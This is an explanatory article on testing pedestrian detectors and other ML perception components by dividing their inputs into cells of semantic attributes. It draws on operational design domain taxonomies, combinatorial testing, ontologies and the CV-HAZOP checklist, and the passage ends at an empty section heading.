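# Testing machine learning perception by semantic attributes and their combinations

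## What does it mean to divide a perception system's inputs by attributes?

A perception model is a trained program that takes in sensor data, most often a camera image, and identifies which objects are present, what kind they are and where they are. In a self-driving car, it sits between the sensors and the software that chooses a path, so that software cannot plan around a person the model misses. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design. The perception module receives data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, works out where the vehicle is, detects lanes, traffic lights and obstacles, and passes all this to the planning module.

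Sahu and Carlan (2024) conclude in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that testers must limit their data while still covering the critical inputs, because testing on data that covers all real-world situations is infeasible. One way to do this is to describe images by properties that people can name, such as the weather, the time of day or how much of a pedestrian is hidden, and then test combinations of those properties.

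### A pedestrian detector and its misses

Most of what follows uses one small example, an emergency-braking system called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera frame, 752 by 480 pixels, to a pedestrian detector. The detector, a standard type of neural network called YOLOv5, returns rectangles with confidence scores, and SMIRK keeps only those that score at least 0.448.

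To score the detector, the team compared each box it returned with the true box from the simulator. They divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. A result of 0.5 or more is a correct detection, and anything lower is a false positive. A miss is an image that contains a pedestrian but for which the detector returns no box. In one of their examples, the box is on the pedestrian but much too small, so it counts as a false positive, even though braking would have been the right response. A tester using a different rule might well call that frame a miss, so a count of misses means little unless the reader knows the matching rule.

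On the developers' internal test set of 139,526 images, the detector found 99.86% of the pedestrians and missed 191. Of those misses, 169 were in just 778 images where the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the frame because the person is entering or leaving the view. The detector missed more than one in five pedestrians in those images, but only 22 of more than 134,000 in the rest. These are simulator results for a small detector from 2022, so they don't show how often a current one fails. But they do show why testers want named groups of images, because the overall average was excellent even though the detector often failed in a condition that every pedestrian who walks into view must pass through.

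### Equivalence classes in ordinary software

Software testers had too many inputs to test long before neural networks, so they grouped them into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that a program handles in the same way. TMAP's *Equivalence partitioning*, a guide for practising testers, describes a lending system in which the borrower's age can be from 0 to 100. If the bank refuses applicants under 18, refers those over 70 to an adviser and processes everyone else automatically, the ages form three classes, and a tester can try 10, 40 and 80 instead of all 101 ages.

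Age 40 can stand for 41 in a test because the program compares the age with 18 and with 70 and then runs the same instructions for both ages. If those instructions contain a mistake, it will probably show at either age. O'Reilly's *Functional Criteria*, a textbook chapter, puts the premise too strongly for real code when it says that within a class the program succeeds on every input or fails on every input. A programmer who writes "over 18" where the bank meant "18 or over" has made an error that appears only at age 18, which is why testers also try the values at the borders. Still, the premise is based on how the program runs, and anyone with the source code can check whether two inputs take the same path.

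In some cases a tool can extract the classes. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) describes a procedure that reads the branching conditions out of a program without running it and builds the input classes from them. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) does something similar for old automotive firmware and has engineers judge whether the resulting classes are correct and readable. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, highly recommends analyzing equivalence classes when deriving test cases, as Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) point out in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*. It was natural to try dividing a detector's inputs into classes too.

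### Why code and pixels are no help

SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, and every image goes through the same layers. No line of its code checks whether a pedestrian is partly hidden or whether it is raining. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs. Training adjusts its parameters so that it classifies as many of the training pictures as possible correctly. If it then labels a cat as a dog, developers can't trace the error to a particular rule or branch and repair it.

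Testers could still try to apply the usual measures of code coverage to the network. One strict measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Cheng and colleagues report that this is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function that the network's units compute. A unit that computes a smooth curve (tanh) has no branches, so there is nothing to cover. A unit of the common ReLU type passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so it acts as a two-way switch, and many thousands of switches have too many possible combinations of settings to test. They also doubt that covering the switches would help much, since nobody can assign a meaning to an individual unit in advance, but they consider research on such internal measures a complement to their own.

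Pixel values are also a poor basis for dividing the inputs. Sorting each pixel of a SMIRK frame into just dark or light would give 2^360,960 classes, a number more than 100,000 digits long. The main problem, though, is that the size of a change in pixel values does not match its effect on the correct answer. Moving a nearby child one step to the left changes thousands of pixel values, but the correct answer is still "one child", a little further left. A child almost 80 metres away occupies only a few pixels, and changing those few can turn a road with a child on it into an empty road.

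So the classes have to come from outside the program, from the way people describe scenes.

### Attributes, values and cells

An attribute is a named property of a scene, an object or an image, with a finite list of values. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021) tests a pedestrian detector on the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset of American road images, which has three attributes that apply to the whole scene. Time of day is daytime, dawn or dusk, or night. Weather is clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, foggy or snowy. Scene type is city street, residential or highway. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) applies a similar approach to a newer kind of model, describing car interiors by features that each have a list or range of values.

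A partition is a division of all inputs into groups that do not overlap and together contain every input. Attributes produce one as follows. Cheng and colleagues treat each attribute as a function C_i that assigns to an image d one value from its list. With n attributes, every image receives a list of n values:

C(d) = (C_1(d), C_2(d), ..., C_n(d))

Two inputs are equivalent if they have the same value for every attribute in the partition, and a cell is a complete set of equivalent inputs. The three Berkeley attributes give 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 cells, and an image of a rainy city street at night belongs to exactly one of them.

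Dividing inputs by attributes works only if each input has exactly one value for each attribute, a condition that is easily broken in practice. Borg and colleagues listed pedestrian speeds of 0, 1 and 3 metres per second for SMIRK's driving scenarios, but their image data also contain people walking at 2 metres per second. Ranges would close this gap, and the team used them for distance (under 25 metres, 25 to 50, and over 50). Vague words are another problem, because two annotators may disagree about whether a pedestrian is "heavily occluded". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a limit of 70% occlusion for the pedestrians in a dataset, and fails a sample if the annotators did not determine the figure by the defined method, even when the figure is within the limit. If a street scene contains two pedestrians, one hidden behind a van and one in the open, the image has no single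 value for occlusion, so the tester must sort pedestrians instead of images. SMIRK avoids this problem by allowing at most one pedestrian in the scene.

Engineers also group inputs into slices, which are useful for reporting but can overlap, so they do not form a partition as cells do. SMIRK's test report gives separate results for pedestrians who are close, running or male, and a man running near the car belongs to all three groups. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) likewise reports missed pedestrians for an occlusion slice and a small-pedestrian slice, and many pedestrians are both small and occluded.

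### One image in its cell

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues give a complete example in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They use ten attributes to describe a simulated intersection with traffic lights, where a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car.

| Attribute | Number of values | Value in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | day |
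| Haze or fog | 2 | no |
| Street condition | 5 | dry |
| Sky | 3 | cloudy |
| Rain | 2 | no |
| Reflection on road | 2 | no |
| Shadow on road | 2 | yes |
| Type of road user | 2 | child |
| Pose of road user | 3 | pedestrian |
| Contrast with background | 2 | high |

The right-hand column on its own is an abstract test case, a list of attribute values that someone still has to match with an actual image. Countless images would fit the same cell, since the child could wear a different coat, stand a metre further on or have a shop behind it instead of a hedge. The ten attributes don't cover coats or hedges, so dividing images into these cells doesn't reveal any effect such details have on the detector.

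Multiplying the numbers in the middle column gives 11,520 cells. Some of these are impossible or out-of-scope combinations of values, and a constraint is a rule that excludes them. Gladisch and colleagues give the example that a wet or icy street always shows reflections. This excludes two of the five street conditions whenever the reflection value is "no", which removes a fifth of the cells (2,304) and leaves 9,216. Other constraints come from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which developers design a system to work. SMIRK's ODD covers clear daytime weather on rural roads with no other traffic, so a pedestrian in falling snow is possible but out of scope.

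Constraints need care because a wrong one removes real situations from the test plan without any sign that they are missing. For example, a rule that there are no shadows on the road under a cloudy sky seems about as reasonable as the rule on reflections, but it would have removed the table cell that this image belongs to.

### How quickly the cells multiply

Before constraints are applied, the number of cells is the product of the number of values for each attribute. SMIRK's driving scenarios have six attributes: the pedestrian's starting point (3 values), distance from the car (3), appearance (6), speed (3) and crossing angle (5), and the speed of the car (3). That makes 2,430 combinations, even though the developers deliberately limited the system to one pedestrian in good weather.

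The number of combinations grows quickly as descriptions become more detailed. In a separate model, Gladisch and colleagues describe the shape of a road with seven attributes, which give 272,160 combinations, and its lanes with eight, which give 6.8 million. Since any road shape can go with any lane layout, the two together give about 1.8 trillion combinations. They also added road friction, which has four values and so quadruples the total.

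Cheng and colleagues prove that the number of images needed to put one in every cell grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A street could reasonably be described by twenty attributes with three values each, which gives 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 cells. Collecting one image for each cell, at one image per second, would take about 110 years. A test set of 10,000 images could cover at most 10,000 of those cells, or roughly 0.0003%.

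Constraints do not make the number of cells manageable. The rule about reflections removed a fifth of the cells, but adding one attribute with three values would triple the number. Using fewer values per attribute helps more, since twenty attributes with two values each give only about a million cells. However, having fewer cells means that each one contains a more varied set of images. For example, "day or night" puts noon and dusk in the same cell.

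### What a partition leaves open

Anyone who divides inputs this way has to decide whether the attributes are the right ones, which combinations to test, and what a result on one image in a cell implies about the rest of that cell.

Testing combinations of attributes cannot cover a property that is missing from the list of attributes. In SMIRK, for example, none of the six attributes in the driving scenarios records whether the pedestrian touches the edge of the frame, which is where nearly all the misses in the internal image test occurred. The team caught the problem because they had also defined a separate slice for these cases, knowing from earlier work that occlusion is hard for detectors.

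There are billions of cells, too many to test them all. Testers usually use covering arrays instead, which are small sets of test cases in which every valid combination of values for, say, any two attributes appears at least once. This is reasonable if failures depend on only a few attributes at a time, but a set built from pairs may miss a failure that occurs only when five conditions coincide.

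For engineers used to ordinary code, the least familiar problem is probably how far they can generalize from one result to the other inputs in its cell.

In the lending program, a test at age 40 also covers 41 because the program runs the same instructions for both. Two images in the same cell share only a description, so testers need separate evidence for the uniformity assumption, which holds that a model behaves alike on all images in a cell. Wiesbrock asks for cells fine enough that all samples in a cell are likely to have the same failure rate, but concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly work out such a division systematically. For example, in the 778 SMIRK images with the pedestrian at the edge of the frame, the detector found the pedestrian in 609 and missed 169, so a tester who drew one image at random would have seen a correct detection nearly four times out of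 five.

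## Which attributes do operational design domain standards supply?

Testers can start from the attributes in taxonomies that standards bodies have published for the operational design domains (ODDs) of road vehicles. An ODD taxonomy is a tree that divides broad conditions, such as weather, into more specific ones, such as rainfall and then heavy rain. It is meant to help developers state where and when an automated vehicle may drive. To define cells for a perception model, testers need to repair some of the taxonomy's lists and add attributes that it lacks.

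### PAS 1883, ISO 34503 and OpenODD

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883 in August 2020, with Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick as its technical author. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) gives a minimum set of attributes for vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only under certain conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

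The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) drew on this work for *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using ISO 34503 and removed the content that the ISO standard replaced. The new edition, *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A developer today would therefore take the taxonomy from ISO 34503. The numerical classes below come from the 2020 edition of PAS 1883.

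OpenODD is a data model with a set of file formats for writing an ODD down, and the user supplies the list of attributes. ASAM (2025), an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. Andreas Richter, who manages ODD work at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, called OpenODD "taxonomy-agnostic" in a talk covered in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026).

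### Three branches and six layers

Khastgir's tree has three main branches. Scenery is everything that does not move, including road types, lanes, signs, junctions, tunnels, buildings and roadworks. Environmental conditions are the weather, particles in the air, light and wireless connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic, including parked vehicles, and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is an attribute. ISO 34503 has the same three branches.

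German researchers working on scenario-based testing developed another way to organize much the same things, the six-layer model of a driving scene.

| Layer | Examples | Branch in PAS 1883 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | lanes, markings, signs | scenery |
| 2. Roadside structures | buildings, trees, street lamps | scenery |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | roadworks, detours | scenery |
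| 4. Dynamic objects | vehicles, pedestrians | dynamic elements |
| 5. Environmental conditions | rain, fog, daylight | environmental conditions |
| 6. Digital information | messages between vehicles | environmental conditions |

The layers describe a particular scene, so layer 4 would include each pedestrian's position and movement, whereas an ODD usually records only that pedestrians may be present. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that Mendiboure and colleagues compared several taxonomies and arrived at another grouping, with six categories that include digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities. The choice of branches matters little for testing, because moving an attribute from one branch to another leaves the cells unchanged. The layers are mainly useful as a reminder to look for kinds of things the list has missed.

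### Rain and light down to the numbers

The weather and light branches end in numerical classes.

| Condition | Suggested classes |
|---|---|
| Rainfall (mm per hour) | light: under 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: over 100 |
| Ambient light (lux) | night: under 1; low ambient light: between night and day; day: over 2,000 |
| Cloud cover (eighths of the sky) | clear: 0 to 1; few clouds: 1 to 2; scattered: 3 to 4; broken: 5 to 7; overcast: 8 |

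For daytime, the light branch also includes the sun's height above the horizon and whether the sun is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side. Artificial light, such as street lamps and oncoming headlights, is a separate entry.

A rainfall rate also depends on the duration and area over which it is measured, and Khastgir requires developers to state both. Suppose a shower of 30 mm/h lasts four minutes in an otherwise dry hour. The average over any minute of the shower is 30 mm/h, which is heavy rain, but the average over the hour is 2 mm/h, which is light rain. A camera frame from the middle of the shower could therefore be labelled as heavy or light rain. The one-minute average describes the image better, but a tester who relies on hourly weather station records will not have it.

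The classes for rain, wind and cloud are suggestions, and users may choose their own. The wind classes are those of the Beaufort scale, whose speeds strictly apply 10 metres above open, flat ground. Khastgir warns that ordinary weather reports need some interpretation before they apply to a vehicle.

Developers can also set a limit in the middle of a class. PAS 1883 includes the ODD for an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, part of the Capri project. This ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s. The rain limit falls within the class "heavy rain" and the wind limit within "near gale" (13.9 to 17.1 m/s). An image labelled "heavy rain" might therefore show conditions inside or outside the trial's ODD.

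### Writing an ODD in a formal language

An ODD can be a checklist, sentences or a machine-readable file. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* (Shakeri, 2024) shows the underlying structure with two attributes: road type (motorway, regional or rural) and time of day (day or night). They give 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, which are the cells of a small partition. If a developer rules out rural roads at night, the ODD is the remaining five cells.

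A checklist with one row per attribute cannot express a rule that excludes rural roads at night but allows each separately, because both rows would be ticked. Khastgir gives the similar example of an ODD that permits motorways only when there is no rain, and recommends using text for such cases. In another of his examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Testers can treat these rules as constraints on combinations of attributes.

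Software can check an ODD that is written in a formal language. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ISO 34503 taxonomy in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. In the paper's template, lane width must be a number between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, so a typing error such as 28 fails the check. The direction of travel has no default, so the developer must choose right-hand or left-hand traffic before the software will produce a complete ODD.

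The language also needs a rule for conditions the developer does not list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the ODD to farm machinery, describes OpenODD's two modes. A restrictive definition excludes unlisted conditions, and a permissive one includes them. If an ODD does not mention fog, the tester needs foggy images only under a permissive definition. The level of detail can also change what must be tested. Under PAS 1883, a developer who permits a broad category must handle everything within it, so permitting "rain" without a limit includes cloudbursts.

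### Turning a list of permissions into a partition

An ODD states which conditions a vehicle may drive in, and those conditions can overlap without causing problems. The Capri trial permitted "day, night, cloudiness, artificial illumination". An overcast night under street lamps matches three of these and is allowed. In a partition, however, every image needs exactly one value per attribute, so a tester would have to split this list into separate attributes for ambient light, cloud cover and artificial light.

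Some numerical classes also overlap. A sky that is one-eighth cloud is both "clear" and "few clouds", and a rain rate of exactly 7.6 mm/h is both moderate and heavy. A rule that assigns each boundary value to one class is enough to fix this.

Gaps in the lists are a bigger problem. The rainfall list has no class for dry weather, which would strictly count as light rain because 0 is less than 2.5. The road surface list contains ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wet road and contamination (such as leaves or oil), but not "dry". Its conditions also overlap, because a flooded road is wet and may be covered in leaves. One solution is to make each of the seven conditions a yes-or-no attribute, so that a dry, clean road has "no" for all seven, but this gives 2^7 = 128 combinations before constraints. Another is to use a single attribute with a "dry" value and a rule for which condition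 takes priority, but this loses information about the other conditions.

The snowfall attribute is harder to repair. Its classes depend on how far a person can see, and Khastgir applies them only when snow alone affects visibility. An image with both snow and fog therefore has no snowfall class.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extends part of the ISO 34503 taxonomy to 232 visual concepts, such as road markings, signs and weather conditions, and collects ten images of each. Many of the images could have shown several concepts at once, so the team labelled each one only with its dominant concept. This saved labelling work, but the team could then measure only how often a model found the main concept, not how often it reported one that was absent. Sorting the images into groups that don't overlap would require a yes or no for every concept,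 which gives 2^232 possible combinations (about 7 × 10^69).

### Where to cut a continuous condition

Rain and light vary continuously, so the tester has to divide them into a finite number of values, a step called discretization. A simple rule avoids both gaps and overlaps. Choose cut points c_1 < c_2 < ... < c_m and give a measurement x the class number

k(x) = the number of cut points that are less than or equal to x

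This always gives m + 1 classes, and each x belongs to exactly one. With cut points at 2.5, 7.6, 50 and 100 mm/h, a rate of 8 or exactly 7.6 gives k = 2, the heavy class. Dry weather and light rain both give k = 0, so the tester needs another cut point just above zero to separate them. For the Capri trial, an extra cut point just above 10 mm/h would separate the heavy rain inside the ODD from the heavy rain outside it.

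The rule does not help the tester choose cut points. ODD boundaries exist to support yes-or-no decisions. In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM requires every attribute to have a sharp boundary between inside and outside, because a vehicle has to decide whether it may continue. A rainfall limit of 10 mm/h can suit that purpose even if a pedestrian is no harder to see at 11 mm/h than at 9.

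Khastgir gives no detector results for the suggested thresholds, and there is no obvious physical reason why images should suddenly become harder at 7.6 mm/h. He notes that the effect of rain on a vehicle may depend on drop size as well as the amount of water, so two showers with the same rate could affect a camera differently. "Low ambient light" covers everything from 1 to 2,000 lux, which puts a street at 3 lux in the same class as a dull afternoon at 1,500 lux. "Day" also includes difficult conditions, such as a low sun straight ahead, which can dazzle a camera at well over 2,000 lux.

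The thresholds are therefore a starting point, and testers should check them against the model they are testing. They could plot the share of missed pedestrians against the rain rate and place more cut points where the curve is steep. That requires a measured rain rate for every image, which many datasets lack. The weather label in the Berkeley data, for example, is just "rainy". Another drawback of extra cut points is that the number of cells grows quickly. Splitting every class of three attributes in two gives eight times as many cells.

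### An ODD for trains

Wiesbrock's example of automatic train operation shows how much of an ODD depends on the vehicle. The system has to detect obstacles on or near the track. His model includes the track, the signals along it, roads that cross it, points of interest, actors and environmental conditions. A tester could reuse the weather attributes from a road taxonomy, but lanes have no equivalent on a railway, and roads matter mainly where they meet the track.

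Wiesbrock also argues that an ODD needs more than categories and logical rules, so he adds probabilities to the model. His example is that it is usually warmer in summer than in winter. Treating this tendency as a constraint would wrongly exclude a cold day in July.

### Two images with the same ODD values

Suppose a car is driving at 30 mph on a straight, level minor road. The asphalt is dry and the sky is clear, with the sun behind the car and the light at 20,000 lux. There is a building beside the road, a parked car and one pedestrian. The following two images both fit this description.

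| Property | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian | 10 m | 50 m |
| Pose | standing, 1.75 m tall | crouching, 1 m tall |
| Part hidden by the parked car | none | lower 60% |
| Clothing and background | red coat, pale wall | grey coat, grey wall |
| Camera lens | clean | smeared |

The pedestrian's height in the image follows from the geometry of a simple camera:

h = f × H / Z

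H is the person's real height, Z is the distance and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, the pedestrian in image A is 1,000 × 1.75 / 10 = 175 pixels tall. The one in image B is 1,000 × 1 / 50 = 20 pixels tall, and the parked car hides all but 8 of them. If both people are half a metre wide, the visible part of the person covers a rectangle of 175 × 50 = 8,750 pixels in image A and 8 × 10 = 80 pixels in image B. The detector has about 1% as many pixels to use in image B, and those pixels are blurred and nearly the same colour as the wall.

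These images are invented, but SMIRK's misses at the edge of the frame are a similar case from actual tests, since neither weather nor road type distinguishes those images from the rest.

The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 has no attributes for occlusion, apparent size, contrast with the background, pose or clothing. This omission makes sense because an operator can keep a vehicle in the depot when it rains too hard, but can't control what the people it encounters are wearing. Occlusion and apparent size also depend on the camera's position and change from one frame to the next. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503, treats the behaviour of road users as part of a scenario, not the ODD.

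Sensor condition is a less clear-cut omission. A smeared lens is part of the vehicle's own state, and the contents list of the published ISO standard (ISO, 2023) includes an annex on operational design conditions, a broader concept that covers conditions internal to the vehicle. A tester who works only from the three main branches would still miss sensor condition.

Ünal and colleagues partly covered image difficulty by adding 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read, but they left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialized detectors already exist for them. Testers of a pedestrian detector need to get the missing attributes elsewhere, such as from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision.

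### Reasons to use a standard taxonomy anyway

Despite these gaps, a standard lets different organizations use the same terms. Richter told the ASAM seminar that the industry is not always clear about what it means by "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios". He wants definitions that people and machines read the same way, so manufacturers and authorities can share them. Volkswagen still has its own internal taxonomy, so organizations that share a file format may still use different attributes.

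Standard attributes also let testers trace a test to the condition it covers. The draft of ISO 34503 requires developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover, and regulators increasingly ask for this kind of evidence. Traceability is especially useful when the ODD changes. If the Capri team raised its rain limit from 10 to 20 mm/h, testers who had recorded rain rates could search for images in the new range, while those who had used a label such as "bad weather" would have to inspect the labelled images again.

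The same attributes can support monitoring on the road. Khastgir requires an automated vehicle to monitor itself and its ODD attributes as it drives, although a safety operator may watch the attributes during a trial. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, it can hand control back to a driver, switch to a more limited mode or stop safely. When the test results use the same attributes, the operator can also check whether the system has been tested under the current conditions.

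Ünal and colleagues tested whether general models that process images and text could recognize ODD conditions from camera images without special training. The best prompts they tried combined definitions, step-by-step reasoning and separate expert roles for signs, markings, weather and so on. Most of the images show daytime scenes, and each was chosen to show its concept clearly, so the results provide little evidence about borderline conditions, where monitoring is hardest.

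Occlusion and contrast are much harder to monitor than rain. A vehicle can measure rainfall before it encounters a pedestrian, but it cannot measure how occluded a pedestrian is without first detecting that pedestrian. Developers therefore have to include such attributes in the test set before deployment, alongside those from the standard.

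## How do ontologies and hazard checklists complete the list of attributes?

Standard taxonomies have no entries for occlusion, contrast or a dirty lens, so testers have to find such attributes in other ways. One is to build an ontology, a more detailed model of the scene, and take the attributes from it. Another is to list what could go wrong at each point between the light source and the algorithm, as in the CV-HAZOP checklist.

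### From an ontology to a test generator

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and their relations. Unlike a taxonomy such as PAS 1883, it can specify that a scene contains up to two pedestrians and that each has a speed and a position. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) presents two algorithms that convert an ontology into input for a combinatorial test generator. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023), developers usually then store the generated scenarios in a database, fill in the details and keep the critical ones.

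*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the conversion to automatic emergency braking. The system includes brake control as well as object detection, but the steps would be the same for a detector alone.

1. **Concepts and relations.** The team began with the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. These describe seven classes of scenario, such as a child crossing from behind an obstruction. The ontology covers all seven with four concepts (the scenario, the test car, the other vehicles and the pedestrians) and three relations, which state that the scenario contains the other three.
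2. **Variables.** Each attribute of each possible participant becomes a variable. A pedestrian has seven, including type, speed and position, and a scenario has at most two pedestrians, which makes 14 variables.
3. **Values.** Each variable takes its values from the protocols, plus the value NULL for a participant who is absent.
4. **Constraints.** The algorithm adds rules against impossible combinations, such as two vehicles in the same place. If a scenario has one pedestrian, all seven variables of the second must be NULL.

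The last rule has this form:

(number of pedestrians = 1) ⇒ (speed_2 = NULL and type_2 = NULL and ...)

The model needs the converse as well. Otherwise, a scenario with two pedestrians could include one who has a speed but no position.

A test generator produced 978 abstract test cases from this model to cover all valid pairs of values, or 21,418 to cover all valid triples. Scripts turned each case into a file for the simulator, and the car failed the test if it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian.

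The number of tests also depends on how the conversion combines the concepts. *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) gives a toy example in which a text has up to two sentences and a sentence has up to two words. One algorithm generates 15 test sentences, then treats each sentence as a single value. Adding "no sentence" makes 16 values, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of sentences. Only the empty text is invalid, so the text needs 255 tests. Klück and colleagues instead pass each concept's variables up to the concept above it. In the toy example, the words would remain separate variables with four values each, and each pair of variables would have at most 16 combinations to cover.

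### Scenes with several pedestrians

An ontology partitions the inputs in much the same way as a list of attributes does. Wiesbrock compares this partitioning to the classification trees of conventional testing, where choosing one value for every variable gives one class of inputs. An ontology can also give each pedestrian a separate occlusion variable, so an image with one hidden pedestrian and one visible pedestrian belongs to a single cell of the partition.

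This requires a rule for numbering the pedestrians, or the same image could belong to two cells. In the braking scenarios, pedestrian 1 comes from the right and pedestrian 2 from the left. Testers working with photographs could number people by their distance from the camera. The ontology also limits the number of pedestrians, so a street with three has no cell unless the testers add seven more variables or a value such as "three or more".

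The pedestrian variables in the braking model describe type, position and movement, but not contrast with the background or how much of the body is hidden. Herrmann, Witt and colleagues propose an ontology specifically for perception in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, which includes features that become important with neural networks. They used it to create a synthetic test dataset for a use case similar to Euro NCAP's.

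### Zwicky boxes

Experts who build these models need a format they can all read. Gladisch and colleagues use a Zwicky box, a table named after the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. Each row lists the possible values of one attribute. The attribute is called a dimension and its values are called alternatives. The row for pose, for example, has the alternatives pedestrian, jogger and cyclist. Their ten-attribute model of a child at an intersection is a Zwicky box with seven rows for the visual environment and three for the road user.

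Computer vision specialists can fill in one box for visual appearance while driver assistance specialists fill in another for the road layout. A tool then merges the boxes into one model and exports it to the test generator. Merging can create impossible combinations, such as an icy street from one box with high friction from another, so someone has to check for constraints between boxes.

The team also tried adding an attribute late. For their combined model of roads and lanes, 420 tests covered all pairs of values. After adding road friction, they generated a new test set from scratch and still needed only 420 tests, because each test could also include a friction value. When they kept the old tests, which all assumed normal friction, they needed 63 more. When they instead gave the old tests random friction values, they needed no more tests in nine of ten trials and one more in the tenth.

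Varying conditions in a test set is therefore useful even before anyone has listed them as attributes. The settings for simulated images usually record what varied, but someone has to go back and label every photograph for the new attribute, which could cost more than taking the missing pictures.

### Guide words for a camera image

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, began in the chemical industry. Analysts go through a plant one part at a time and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to properties such as flow or pressure. For each combination, they ask what the deviation could mean and what it would cause.

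Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP. They followed information instead of a chemical, tracing it from light sources and objects through a medium such as air to the camera and then to the algorithm. They split the camera into optics and electronics and added interactions between objects as a separate location, which gave seven locations to analyze.

Each location has parameters, such as the texture, position and reflectance of an object. Sahu and Carlan cite one entry from the list, in which the parameter "light source intensity" combined with the guide word "more" gives the hazard "overexposure of lit objects". Entries also include the consequences for the system and an example from a particular application, such as face detection.

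The same procedure could fill some of the gaps in the ODD taxonomies. For example, applying "less" to the lens's transparency suggests dirt or a smear, and applying "part of" to an object's position suggests a pedestrian only partly inside the frame, as in most of SMIRK's misses.

The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, and applying 17 guide words to each gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some combinations have no sensible meaning and others have several, so the final list has 947 entries. Nine experts worked on the list over a year, with at least three covering each location.

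A parameter can serve as an attribute, with values such as "less", "normal" and "more". The checklist's entries don't form a partition, because one image can be both overexposed and blurred. Zendel and colleagues describe all images with glare as an equivalence class, which a few images can represent. This class seems too broad, since glare is harmless in a corner of the sky but not in front of a pedestrian. In their own trial of the checklist, they recommended test sets in which each hazard gradually becomes stronger, so that testers can see where an algorithm starts to fail.

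### What the checklist found in stereo datasets

The team tried the checklist on stereo matching, which estimates depth by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. Six experts went through the 947 entries. They judged that 552 did not apply to stereo vision and that another 106 could not be decided from the images alone, which left 289.

They then looked for those 289 hazards in three popular datasets, KITTI (road scenes) and two editions of Middlebury (indoor scenes). KITTI contained the most, as expected, since it was the largest and the only one recorded outdoors. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, concludes that existing stereo datasets focus on standard situations and include few hazards.

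The team also checked whether the hazards made matching harder. They outlined the affected areas and ran six algorithms, counting a pixel as wrong if its estimated shift between the two images was off by more than two pixels. As a control, they placed a box of the same size at 100 random positions for each outline. Error rates in the random boxes were close to those for whole images, while error rates in the outlined areas were higher. The difference was statistically significant overall, though for one algorithm the same trend did not reach significance.

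These were conventional algorithms that neural networks have since replaced, so the size of the effect is mostly of historical interest. The KITTI results were also erratic, because reflections and dark materials disturb the laser scanner that supplies the correct depth. Still, the experiment supports the claim that experts with a checklist can identify difficult areas, though it does not measure how many they missed.

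Zendel then used the hazards to plan WildDash, a dataset for recognizing what each part of a road scene shows. Its public benchmark includes negative tests, which use images outside the task to check whether an algorithm withholds an answer as it should. For the larger WildDash 2, classifiers searched for frames with visual hazards, which sped up collection.

### Working back from defects

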